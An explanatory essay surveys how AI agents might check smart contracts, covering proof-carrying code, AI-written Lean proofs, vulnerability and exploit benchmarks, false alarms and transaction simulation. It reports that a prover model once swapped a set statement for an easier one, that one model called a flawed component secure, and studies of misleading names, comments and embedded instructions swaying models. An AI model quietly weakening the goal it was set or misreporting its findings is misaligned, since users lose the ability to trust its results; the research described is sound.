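In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from strangers. The recipient sets a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the program and the policy exactly what must be proved, then checks the supplier's proof step by step. This check is fast and simple, and the supplier is left with the task of finding the proof, which may be hard. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

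The method would suit an agent because it doesn't require trust in the author or in an auditor. A thief whose contract takes a caller's tokens can't provide a valid proof that it never does, but can still provide a valid proof of something else, such as that the balances add up. The agent, or whoever deploys it, therefore has to choose the policy rather than accept whichever property the supplier offers.

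A missing proof is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest developers rarely provide suitable proofs either. Buterin observes that machine-checkable proofs have existed for nearly 60 years but remained niche, largely because they are cumbersome to write. Developers who do verify a contract usually want to protect the project and its depositors, so they may not prove the properties an individual caller needs.

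An agent could still refuse every contract that lacks a suitable proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 50 of them unsafe, suppose that 20 of the 950 safe calls go to contracts with such a proof. An agent that accepted only those 20 would reach a recall of 100%, provided the policy and its assumptions covered every way to lose money. But it would also refuse 930 safe calls, a false positive rate of 98%.

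Such a rule might suit a company's treasury agent that uses the same few contracts every day, but not an agent that trades new tokens. Reusing proofs could make the rule less restrictive. If a hundred projects deploy identical bytecode, one proof may cover them all, though the agent would have to check that each copy started with permitted settings and calls only contracts that meet the proof's assumptions.

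### When models write the proofs

AI models now produce machine-checked proofs of hard mathematical theorems, and developers have begun to use these models on code. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification applied this approach to cryptographic code written in Rust. Tools translate the code into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, write the proofs. The AI systems can make mistakes, but the kernel rejects invalid proofs. However, the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful to the Rust code or whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

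The contract developer leonardoalt has tried something close to proof-carrying code in a project called *evm-smith*. AI wrote WETH, a token that represents ether one for one, directly as 86 bytes of bytecode, along with a complete Lean proof of the contract's solvency that takes reentrancy into account. A person doesn't have to trust a compiler and has to read only the specification. But WETH is one of the simplest useful contracts, and a lending market has far more rules.

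Buterin suggests that users let a model work on a proof unsupervised for hours and then check only the statement it proved. That check is necessary because when he tried this with Leanstral, a small model trained for Lean, it once replaced the statement he had set with an easier one. An agent can guard against this by writing the statement and its definitions itself and accepting only the proof from the model or from a contract's supplier. No human needs to read the proof. zkSecurity says it serves only to convince the kernel, and suspects that reading Lean proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

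Making proofs easier to find would also change who has to supply them. Necula gave the task to the code's supplier because finding a proof is the hard part. If a model can find one in a few hours, an agent considering a large deposit could first try to prove from the bytecode that the contract satisfies the agent's policy. A proof would establish that this version of the contract satisfies that policy. If the model found no proof, the contract might be unsafe, or the model might have missed a proof that exists. An agent that wants to make a quick trade couldn't wait hours for the attempt to finish.

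Models can also help write the properties. PropertyGPT, a research tool from 2024, starts from a collection of properties that experts wrote for existing contracts. For a new contract, it looks up the properties of similar code and has a language model adapt them. It uses compiler errors to repair the drafts, then passes the properties to a prover. This works best for familiar kinds of contract, and the adapted properties mostly reflect what developers wanted to prove. A model that has only the code to work from may write properties that match what the code does, including its mistakes. For Euler's donation function, it might write a property that requires the user to have enough tokens to donate but omits the rule about covering the loan.

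For a simple token, choosing the property is probably now the main difficulty, since a model can write the proof and the kernel can check it. Workshop slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation make a similar point, that AI's skill at proving theorems leaves people more time for specifications. For a contract as complex as Balancer's, the proof has also been a serious obstacle. Certora had to simplify the mathematics twice, but its tool relies on automatic solvers, and a model writing a proof in Lean might get further.

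Buterin thinks formal verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the code, but warns that a precise statement of the goal is sometimes no simpler than the code. A few lines can state a token holder's main requirements, that nobody else can take the tokens and that the holder can sell them. A depositor in a lending market also depends on prices, on other users' collateral and on how quickly someone sells that collateral after a default. A useful property would have to include assumptions about all of these, and the agent would have to judge whether those assumptions are realistic.

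Developers can test a set of properties before relying on it. Certora's software makes small changes to a contract and runs the proof again. If the altered contract still passes, the properties may have a gap. Buterin recommends checking the program against properties collected from several people, who are unlikely to all forget the same thing. An agent's developers could combine the two ideas by adding known traps, such as a ban on selling, to an honest token and confirming that each altered version violates at least one of the agent's properties.

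## How many flaws language models find

Static analysis tools and provers need somebody to define a flaw in advance, either as a general rule or as a property of one contract. A language model can work without such a definition by reading the function names, comments and documentation, inferring what the contract is for, and looking for code that doesn't fit that purpose. In principle, it could notice that a lender such as Euler Finance has to check that its users' loans stay covered by collateral.

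In 2023, David and colleagues gave two early models 52 DeFi contracts that attackers had already robbed. The models named the right type of flaw in about 40% of cases and raised many false alarms. Susan and colleagues also describe earlier work as having satisfactory recall but a large false positive rate. GPTScan, from 2024, used a GPT model to pick out functions that might contain a logic flaw, then ordinary program analysis to confirm it.

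Later studies mostly test agents, which can run tools and try things out, on one of two tasks. In detection, the agent writes a report and the researchers compare it with a list of known flaws. In exploitation, the agent has to take money out of the contract on a private copy of the chain. Detection is closer to what a caller needs, but exploitation is easier to score because researchers only have to check whether the money moved.

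### Simulated thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published an exploitation study with the AI company Anthropic. They took 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 from the DeFiHackLabs collection. For each contract, the agent had the source code and an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts (51.11%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

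To limit the effect of memory, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these contracts, or 55.8%. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts whose thefts came after its own, later cutoff.

These figures overstate what a single check would achieve. A contract counted as solved if any of the models succeeded in any of eight attempts, whereas an agent about to make a purchase would normally ask one model once. Every contract also had a flaw, and the agents were told to find it, so the study could not measure how often a model wrongly flags a safe contract.

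In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently deployed token contracts with no known flaws, published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found two flaws that nobody had reported. One was a reward calculator that changed balances when it should only have read them, and the other was a missing check on who could collect fees. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000. The experiment shows that agents can find new flaws, but not what share they find, because nobody knows how many the contracts contain.

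The GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The exploits were worth $3,694, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. But $1.22 is trivial for an agent that wants to check one contract before making a large deposit.

The scores rose quickly. In May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported an updated test with 12 thefts from after 1 January 2026, later than the cutoffs of all the models tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, reproduced all 12, including the theft from Truebit, which only one other model could reproduce. The test was small, and the model again had eight attempts at each theft, but no earlier model had come close to a perfect score on unseen cases.

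### EVMbench and its answer key

Most later studies use EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the flaws in the benchmark come from 40 audits, most of them public contests on the platform Code4rena, where independent auditors compete to find flaws for a reward. A few come from the security review of Tempo, a payments blockchain.

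In the detection task, an agent reads a whole code repository and writes a report. A second model then judges whether the report contains each flaw on the list. Peng and colleagues tested this judge with deliberately wrong reports and found that it accepted 2.5% of them, while newer judge models accepted fewer than 1%. The grading is therefore fairly reliable, but it measures only recall. It doesn't penalize an agent for reporting flaws that don't exist, or give credit for real flaws that the human auditors missed.

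The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that, at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 45.6% of 120 flaws, more than any other model, and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72%. OpenAI's own announcement gives 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71.0%. OpenAI probably removed three flaws after the launch, though the announcement gives no reason. Other researchers have continued to use the set of 120, and the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

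The exploitation task uses a selected subset of flaws (24 from 16 of the audits in Peng and colleagues' version) and gives the agent a clear goal. Its results therefore don't show that agents exploit more flaws than they can find. OpenAI observed that agents trying to drain a contract keep going until they have taken all the money, while agents asked for an audit sometimes stop after finding one problem.

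The answer key contains mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the part of the benchmark based on audits from after August 2025 and judged that at least four of the flaws listed as "high severity" could not be exploited. In one, a subtraction can supposedly wrap round to a huge number, but the contract's version of Solidity prevents this. In another, a trader can supposedly cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the field that the second one needs.

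An agent that correctly dismissed all four would have lost 3.3 percentage points. That could reorder the middle of the ranking, where neighbouring agents are often only one or two flaws apart, but it would not change the overall conclusion. OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset, so there may be more such errors.

### Code the models had not seen

OpenZeppelin's other objection is contamination. Most of the audit reports are old enough to have been in the models' training data. EVMbench blocks internet access during the test, but that does not stop a model from recalling reports it saw in training. OpenZeppelin gives knowledge cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2.

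Peng and colleagues repeated the EVMbench detection test with 26 combinations of model, settings and surrounding software. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, with 47.5%. They then tested eight of the combinations on the 22 thefts they had collected, all of which happened after the models' release. Seven of the eight did better on these thefts than on EVMbench, though they should have done much worse if memory explained most of their EVMbench scores. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 thefts that the researchers could grade for it (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex at its "high" setting rose from 22.5% to 59.1%.

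This does not show that contamination is harmless, because the two tests differ in difficulty. Each incident has a single flaw, which was serious enough that a thief found and used it. Six of the 22 flaws were so plain that all or nearly all the agents found them. No agent found four of the others, and only one agent in eight found each of another five. With 20 graded cases, Opus 4.6's true detection rate could also be between about 43% and 82%.

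A larger test does show a drop in scores on later incidents. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 541 incidents in DeFiHackLabs. Given a contract's address, the agent must fetch the code itself and name both the type of flaw and the function that contains it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% on incidents from before 2025 and 20.9% on the 86 later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 39.1% to 26.7%.

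Huang and colleagues treat all 86 later incidents as unseen by the models, but that is doubtful because OpenZeppelin reports that some of the models they tested have cutoffs well into 2025. If some of these incidents were in the training data, the real drop may be larger than the one they measured. But newer contracts may also be harder, which would lower scores without any contamination. Xiao and colleagues found no fall in the success rate after the cutoffs. Contamination probably inflates some detection scores by ten points or more, but it doesn't explain most of what the models can do.

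Peng and colleagues' results on exploitation looked far worse for the agents. The researchers gave each of five agents six hours per incident for 22 incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. Most agents spent their time reading code and never settled on a plan. Peng and colleagues concluded that EVMbench had made exploitation look easier than it is.

That finding was soon out of date. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12, although under easier conditions. Its agent started with the source code, key facts about the contract and a million units of the chain's currency. In June, Huang and colleagues reported that, given a hint about where the flaw was, GPT-5.5 recovered an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit over 200 cases. For a caller, a working exploit is useful mainly as confirmation. An agent that can demonstrate a theft on a copy of the chain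 knows that its warning is real, but failing to do so doesn't show that the contract is safe.

The most worrying case in Peng and colleagues' study is the EVMbench audit of a wallet contract called Sequence. The contract has two serious flaws in how it checks signatures, and none of the 26 combinations found either. Opus 4.6, the best detector in the study, explicitly listed the flawed component as secure. This is worse than leaving the component out of the report, because it gives the reader a reason not to check it.

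### The software around the model

A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. EVMbench mostly tested each model in its own vendor's scaffold, so it is hard to tell whether a score is due to the model or the scaffold.

Peng and colleagues ran three models in more than one scaffold. In five of six comparisons, models found more flaws with the open-source scaffold OpenCode than with the vendor's own, by up to six flaws out of 120 (five percentage points). More computation did not reliably increase the number of flaws found. GPT-5.3-Codex found 33 at its lowest reasoning setting and 27 at its second highest. Most of these scores come from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

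Newer results suggest that the choice of model matters much more than the scaffold. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the EVMbench detection test with models available in late May 2026. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 flaws, or 65.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 62. The best GPT model in Peng and colleagues' test, less than three months earlier, had found 35. The older model's training data could have included most of the same audit reports, so contamination probably explains little of the increase. When Gao and colleagues ran a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three different scaffolds, it found 32, 34 and 34 flaws.

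Their main aim was to test agent skills. They collected 83 skills for auditing contracts, each typically a few files of checklists, warning signs and report templates, and made all of them available to each agent without telling it to use them. GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 audits, and its score rose to 97 flaws, or 80.8%. Two repeat runs gave 79.2% and 83.3%. Opus 4.8 never loaded a skill, and its score hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with the skills than without them.

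These are the highest EVMbench detection scores in any study discussed here, but only 97 of the 293 findings that GPT-5.5 reported with skills matched the answer key. The rest are either false alarms or real flaws that the human auditors missed, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Reentrancy appears in 41 of the skills and arithmetic precision in 40, but far fewer deal with flaws specific to DeFi, such as manipulated votes. A skill is also third-party code, which an agent has to trust before using it to check anything else.

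### A comparison with one firm's audits

The newest comparison comes from Dedaub, a company that audits contracts and sells analysis tools. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026) describes how Dedaub had AI agents audit the code from eight audits it had already completed, without showing them the reports. Six of the projects were in Solidity, one was in the language Move, and one was for the TON blockchain. The original audits each took two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. Together they found 61 serious flaws, meaning those of critical, high or medium severity.

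The simplest setup Dedaub tested was a single short prompt to a leading model, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The most elaborate were pipelines that map the project, search for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it. For each audit, Dedaub examined each agent's ten most severe findings.

On the six Solidity audits, which had 22 serious flaws, the median setup found 45%, up from 23% in June. All the setups together found 73%, up from 59%. The highest-scoring pipeline found 60%, but it covered only four of the six audits in the second round. It was also the most expensive, at about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for the single prompt. At the single prompt's rate, checking a 500-line token contract would cost around a dollar.

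| Severity, all eight audits | Flaws in Dedaub's reports | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

Agents did best on the most serious flaws, which helps a caller with limited time. The medium-severity flaws they missed tended to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. Results also depended on the programming language. On the Move audit, the agents found only 9 of 28 serious flaws, up from 3 in June.

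The agents also found 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity. Dedaub did these audits before its staff used AI, so the results compare people alone with agents alone and do not show how well the two would do together.

Mansouri acknowledges that the sample is small and that each agent ran only once. The 45% is ten flaws out of 22, so one more or fewer would change it by almost five percentage points. Dedaub chose the audits and judged the findings. If any of the old reports were public, the newer models may have been trained on them, which could explain part of the improvement since June.

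A model's score depends heavily on the test. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 detected 65.8% of the flaws in EVMbench but only 37.5% of those in CyberChainBench, which was still the best result of any model on that test. One reason is that CyberChainBench gives no credit for partly right answers. GPT-5.5 named the correct function in 50.8% of the CyberChainBench cases, and many of the wrong labels came from confusing faulty accounting with price manipulation, which overlap. About a fifth of the contracts also had no published source code. An agent doesn't need the right label to avoid a contract, so 37.5% understates how often it would have had a useful warning.

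### Whether agents will soon audit alone

Writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) expects agents to carry out a growing share of audits. He notes that the best models could exploit fewer than 20% of the most serious contest flaws when work on the benchmark began. Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, went further in a May 2026 post quoted by Gao and colleagues. He calls coding agents "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and argues that defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

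The audit firms are more cautious. Mansouri says that relying on AI agents alone for an audit is not yet a good decision. OpenZeppelin considers expert human review essential, at least for the data used to train and test the models. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents as a first filter, with people supplying knowledge of the project and removing false alarms.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models, and Paradigm has turned the benchmark's software into an auditing agent. Dedaub and OpenZeppelin sell audits. Peng did his work as an intern at BlockSec, which sells security services and employs one of his co-authors. Evidence of rapid progress suits companies that sell models, and a conclusion that people remain necessary suits audit firms. Some evidence runs against these interests and so deserves more weight. Dedaub published 16 serious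 flaws that its own auditors had overlooked, and OpenAI acknowledges that its agents miss a large fraction of flaws.

In March 2026, Peng and colleagues based their scepticism on a detection ceiling of 47.5% and an exploitation rate of zero on fresh incidents. Newer models have exceeded both figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser engine, where Mythos Preview had taken full control in only 21 of 41 cases in May. But that test starts from a known flaw, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can find one. On Dedaub's audits, with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, all the agents together still missed nearly half of the serious flaws.

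Many audit firms now combine the work of people and agents. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for examining it. Over six months, the firm had agents build tools, including a decompiler and a static analyser, along with a formal model that yielded 95 machine-checked proofs. The tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. In this case, the agents helped mainly by making stronger methods practical, and people still decided what to build and what to check.

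An agent about to call a contract seldom has time to commission an audit, because the trade takes place within a minute. Its alternative to a model's opinion is often no review at all. Even a detection rate of 45% is better than that, provided the agent doesn't mistake the result for an audit.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out the rest

Mansouri compares an audit with a bug bounty. A bounty hunter succeeds by finding one serious flaw in any project, and can abandon a difficult contract for an easier one. An auditor has to find as many flaws as possible in one particular project and then say whether it is ready to use.

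Finding one flaw in a contract is much easier than finding all of them. Dedaub's six Solidity projects averaged nearly four serious flaws each. Suppose a contract has four, and an agent has a 45% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It has a 91% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.55⁴), but only a 4% chance of finding all four (0.45⁴). If the agent improves to 80% per flaw, it will almost always find at least one, but it will still miss at least one in about six contracts out of ten.

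The two tasks also differ in how the agent can check its work. It can test a claim that a flaw exists by attacking a copy of the contract, and a failed attempt often shows what to try next. No such experiment confirms that no flaws remain, and a formal proof covers only the property it states.

Even the number of remaining flaws is uncertain, because the answer keys contain only what people found. Dedaub's figures allow a rough estimate, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The agents found 48 serious flaws, of which the auditors had reported 32 and missed 16. The auditors had caught two-thirds of the flaws the agents found. If they also caught two-thirds of all the serious flaws in the code, the 61 they reported would come from a total of about 92. People and agents together found 77, which leaves about 15 that nobody has reported. The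 method assumes that flaws that are hard for people to find are no harder than average for agents. Subtle flaws are probably hard for both, so the true number is likely to be higher.

Missed flaws also limit how much a caller can rely on a clean report. If 100 out of 1,000 contracts have one serious flaw each, as in the earlier Slither example, a model that detects 65% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm would pass 935 contracts, 35 of them flawed. A contract with a clean report would then have a 3.7% chance of being flawed, down from 10%. To lower that chance to 0.1%, the model would have to detect about 99% of the flaws.

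False alarms would make a clean report even less reliable. If the same model wrongly flagged half of the safe contracts, it would pass only 485 contracts, and the 35 flawed ones it missed would make up 7.2% of them. The detection scores above don't account for false alarms, because nearly every contract in those tests was known to have a flaw.

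## Whether language models can tell safe code from unsafe code

An agent about to call a contract must be able to recognise safe contracts as well as find flaws in unsafe ones. If it flags most of the safe ones, it can't do its job, and its user will probably start to ignore its warnings.

The agent also needs to judge code for the right reasons. If a model flags a contract because one of its functions is named `unsafeWithdraw`, the verdict may be correct, but the contract's author could rename the function, and the model might then judge the same code safe.

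### Pairs of nearly identical contracts

A paired test can expose both problems. Each pair has one file with a flaw and an almost identical file without it, like the two earlier withdrawal functions, which differed only in the order of their lines. A model that gives the same answer for both files gets exactly one of them right.

Susan and colleagues tested 15 models on 88 such pairs, or 176 files, covering 49 types of defect. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe files that a model leaves unflagged. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that guesses scores about 0.5.

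In the original files, the file name or a function name revealed which defect the file contained or lacked. Susan and colleagues first tested the models on these files, then on copies with neutral names. They repeated the second test with instructions to reason step by step, with Slither's report on the file, and with both. The averages below are calculated from the published counts and include three models twice, because those models ran both locally and through an online service.

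| Test | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 52% | 29% | 0.616 |
| Neutral names | 31% | 23% | 0.539 |
| Neutral names, step-by-step reasoning | 23% | 16% | 0.531 |
| Neutral names, Slither's report | 38% | 24% | 0.570 |
| Neutral names, Slither's report, step-by-step reasoning | 29% | 14% | 0.575 |

Removing the revealing names lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.08. Grok 4.1 Fast in reasoning mode, the best model on the original files, fell from 0.72 to 0.57 and found 38 flaws instead of 60. With neutral names, the models flagged an average of 31% of the unsafe files and 23% of the safe ones, so they judged both files correctly in somewhere between 8% and 31% of pairs.

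At these rates, a clean report is almost no evidence that a contract is safe. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 contracts were flawed, it would lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.1%.

Without Slither's report, step-by-step reasoning reduced both correct flags and false alarms but did not make the models better at telling the two files apart.

The test has some limits. The drop shows that models use names that give away a defect, but deployed contracts seldom contain such names, and the test does not show how much models rely on ordinary ones. Some of the defects, such as wasteful use of gas or poor documentation, would not cost a caller any tokens. The grading software was 92% accurate and mostly erred by missing correct findings that were worded unusually, so true recall is probably somewhat higher.

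The false positive rate, on the other hand, understates the false alarms an agent would face, because it counts only those about the defect that a pair was designed to test. With neutral names, the models reported an average of 3.4 findings per file, many about other matters. An agent that refused every contract with a finding would refuse far more than 23% of the safe ones.

### When the model copies the tool

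Giving the models Slither's report raised their balanced accuracy by about 0.03 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.04 with it, but they also repeated much of the report. In its thinking mode, Qwen3 30B produced 354% more findings that matched Slither's.

Susan and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models to reason step by step and attempt to disprove Slither's findings. DeepSeek R1 14B still produced 276% more findings that matched Slither's than it had without the report. Many models used the extra reasoning to come up with plausible justifications for Slither's warnings.

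Copying from Slither's report helped on these files. Qwen3 30B found 30 flaws instead of 17 and raised only one more false alarm. Across all the models, correct flags rose by 23% and false alarms by 3%. However, an agent may mistakenly count Slither and the model as two independent opinions when the model is partly repeating Slither. To get a separate opinion, the agent can ask the model for its verdict before showing it the report.

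Other information supplied with the code also influences models' judgments. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code in three programming languages and changed only the accompanying text. One model found a flaw when told that a junior developer had written the code, but missed it when told that a principal security engineer had.

All eight models were susceptible. On the researchers' measure, based on changes in recall and the false positive rate, the wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), followed by an earlier verdict on the code (23.5%) and its author's status (18.4%). Detection of flaws that require understanding what the code means was generally more affected than detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern.

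Alarming information increased the share of unsafe code that the models flagged, but it increased the share of safe code they flagged by nearly as much. Models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw. This would look like an improvement on a test that scores only the verdict. An agent should ask for the faulty lines and an explanation of how they cause a loss, and give little weight to a warning that has neither.

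### Reentrancy, old and new

Susan and colleagues excluded models that cost more than $5 per million tokens, which ruled out flagship models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody seems to have published the same paired test with flagship models, so the test's scores mainly describe cheaper ones. Ressi and colleagues tested nine models on reentrancy alone and found that a test's design can matter as much as the choice of model. The table shows the accuracy of six of those models and of Slither on two sets of contracts.

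| Checker | 432 collected contracts | 143 handwritten contracts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 82% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 53% |
| Slither | 95% | 74% |

Most of the collected contracts use Solidity versions 0.4 and 0.5. Of these 432 contracts, 312 are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would score 72%. The handwritten contracts are the short tests of modern Solidity features described earlier, and many are safe and vulnerable variants of the same scenario. Safe and vulnerable contracts are about equally common in this set, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did little better than that.

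One scenario tests re-entry through a different function. A lock protects the contract's withdrawal function but not its transfer function. A model that treats any lock as proof of safety will wrongly judge the contract safe. To find the flaw, a model has to work out which functions share the same balances and whether the lock covers all of them.

The 96% for o3-mini may also be too high, because o3-mini was one of four models used to check the labels. Whenever one of the four disagreed with a label on the collected contracts, three of the researchers reviewed its explanation. They found nine mislabelled contracts this way, about 2% of the set, which is more than the gap between o3-mini and Slither. Ressi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured o3-mini.

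Both studies tested gpt-oss 20B. Among the handwritten reentrancy contracts, it flagged 75% of the vulnerable ones, and 98% of its flags were correct. In Susan and colleagues' test with neutral names, a local copy of the model found only 24% of the flaws.

The difference probably comes largely from what each study asked the models. Ressi and colleagues explained what reentrancy is, which calls and updates to look for, and how locks work, then asked only about that flaw. Susan and colleagues asked for a general security analysis. They cite an earlier study that reduced false alarms by asking about one type of flaw at a time.

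An agent can use the same approach by asking, for example, whether anyone other than the holder can reduce a balance. It needs a separate question for each kind of loss and may miss a trap that none of its questions covers.

### False alarms on established code

Stronger models also raise false alarms on code that is probably sound. Gao and colleagues tested LogicScan, their detector for business logic flaws, on 200 of the most valuable non-proxy contracts on the market. Most of these contracts had passed audits and run for a long time, so the researchers counted every warning as false. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode raised 40 false alarms, compared with 53 for Slither, 18 for LogicScan and 12 for GPTScan, the earlier tool that combines a GPT model with program analysis.

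The 40 alarms affected at most a fifth of the contracts. An agent that can ask its user about each warning might accept that rate. But GPT-5.2 was much less reliable on the exploited contracts in which Slither had found only one of 70 logic flaws. It found 43 of those 70 flaws and raised 192 false alarms. LogicScan found 66 and raised 19 false alarms, and GPTScan found 16 and raised 14.

LogicScan also uses a language model, but gives it checks from established contracts to compare the code with. The tool retrieves up to five similar functions from a database of these contracts, identifies the checks that most of them make, and prompts the model to check whether the new function lacks any. With each of the three models tested, at least 69% of LogicScan's flags on the exploited contracts were correct, and it found at least 83% of the flaws. One of the three was Qwen3 235B, which had scored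 close to chance in Susan and colleagues' test with neutral names.

About half of LogicScan's 75 false alarms on the exploited and contest contracts came from harmless designs that differed from the majority. In another 13, the required check was in a different function that ran first. The method is also less suited to detecting fraud than mistakes, because it looks for missing checks. A thief can include every usual check and add a function that takes the deposits.

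False alarms were even more common in a study of ordinary software. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested traditional tools, specialised model-based tools and two general coding agents on 24 open-source projects or modules in C/C++ and Java. Of the 6,442 warnings sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false.

The two general agents raised far fewer warnings than most of the other tools, but differed in how often their warnings were correct. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, gave 44 warnings, of which 9 (20%) were false. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, gave 131, of which 103 (79%) were false. Codex made about 32 tool calls for each warning it reported and Claude Code about 21, so Codex may have checked possible problems more thoroughly.

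That comparison probably favors Codex, because Li and colleagues also used Codex to decide which warnings were false, including warnings it had raised itself. They checked 621 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 94%. Codex's caution may also have led it to miss flaws. In a separate test on known Java flaws, it found 64%, while Claude Code found 82%.

In 63% of the false warnings, the tool treated harmless code as dangerous. Another 15% arose because the tool had not followed the code into other functions or files. For example, Claude Code reported that a function failed to release memory after an error, but the function that called it released that memory.

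### When the author wants to mislead the model

In all these tests, the people who wrote the names and comments were not trying to deceive the model. A thief can choose misleading ones. In the BitDao token, for example, a function that could change the transfer rules had a routine name. A model that relies on names to recognise mistakes may also rely on them to judge whether code is malicious.

Misleading comments alone may do little harm when the source is available. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) cites a study by Thornton in which five kinds of misleading comment changed detection rates by no more than five percentage points over 9,366 trials. Schefold explains that a model can compare the comments with the code. That comparison is much harder when the model has only bytecode, which may still contain readable text written by the code's author.

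Schefold tested 22 models on contract bytecode alone, giving each model a single attempt and no tools. The models detected a hidden means of theft in 41.0% of runs on contracts not designed to deceive, and in 21.0% of runs on deceptive ones. Only five models, from two companies, exceeded 50%. Changing the instructions made little difference on the hardest cases, and telling models to ignore instructions embedded in the contract did not help overall. Schefold designed the contracts to be difficult, so the rates do not measure how well models detect typical fraud.

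In some runs, the model described the theft mechanism correctly but accepted the contract's description of it as ordinary bookkeeping and called it benign. An agent that read only the verdict would have been falsely reassured.

Changing a vulnerable contract's code without changing its behavior can make the contract harder to judge, even if its author was honest. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that such changes to 387 contracts cut agents' rate of correctly identifying the flaw from 23.5% to 6.6%.

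An agent needs the names and comments in a smart contract to learn what the contract is supposed to do, so it can't just discard them. But it can read the contract twice. First, it summarises what the author claims the contract does. Then it reads a copy with neutral names and no comments, and lists who can move money out, under what conditions, and who can change those conditions. If the list includes a power that the summary omits or misdescribes, the agent has a specific reason not to proceed.

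The agent should then compare that list with its own policy instead of asking the model whether the contract seems legitimate. If the policy forbids deposits that an owner can withdraw, the agent refuses the contract even if the model labels the withdrawal function benign. This would prevent errors in which the model finds the mechanism but judges it harmless, though not those in which it misses the mechanism. The second kind of error strengthens the case for refusing contracts without published source.

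## Simulating the transaction and guarding against later changes

An agent can also find out what a call does by simulating the transaction. A program copies the current state of the chain, executes the proposed call on the copy and records what changed. The real chain stays as it was, and if the result is bad, the agent doesn't send the transaction.

### What a simulation shows

Suppose an agent wants to swap 25,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, for WETH. The simulator runs the swap from the wallet's address and records the wallet's balances before and after. It also lists every spender that could still take tokens after the call. If the wallet owns any contracts, the simulator checks that it still owns them, because a call can transfer ownership of a company's vault without moving any money at the time.

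A simulation shows what a specific call, with its exact arguments, would do in every contract it reaches. It doesn't depend on published source code, and misleading names and comments don't affect the result. It can expose harm that a review of the contract would miss, such as an approval that names a thief as the spender of an honest token. However, it follows only one path through the code, so simulating a deposit won't reveal a function that lets the contract's owner withdraw the deposited funds.

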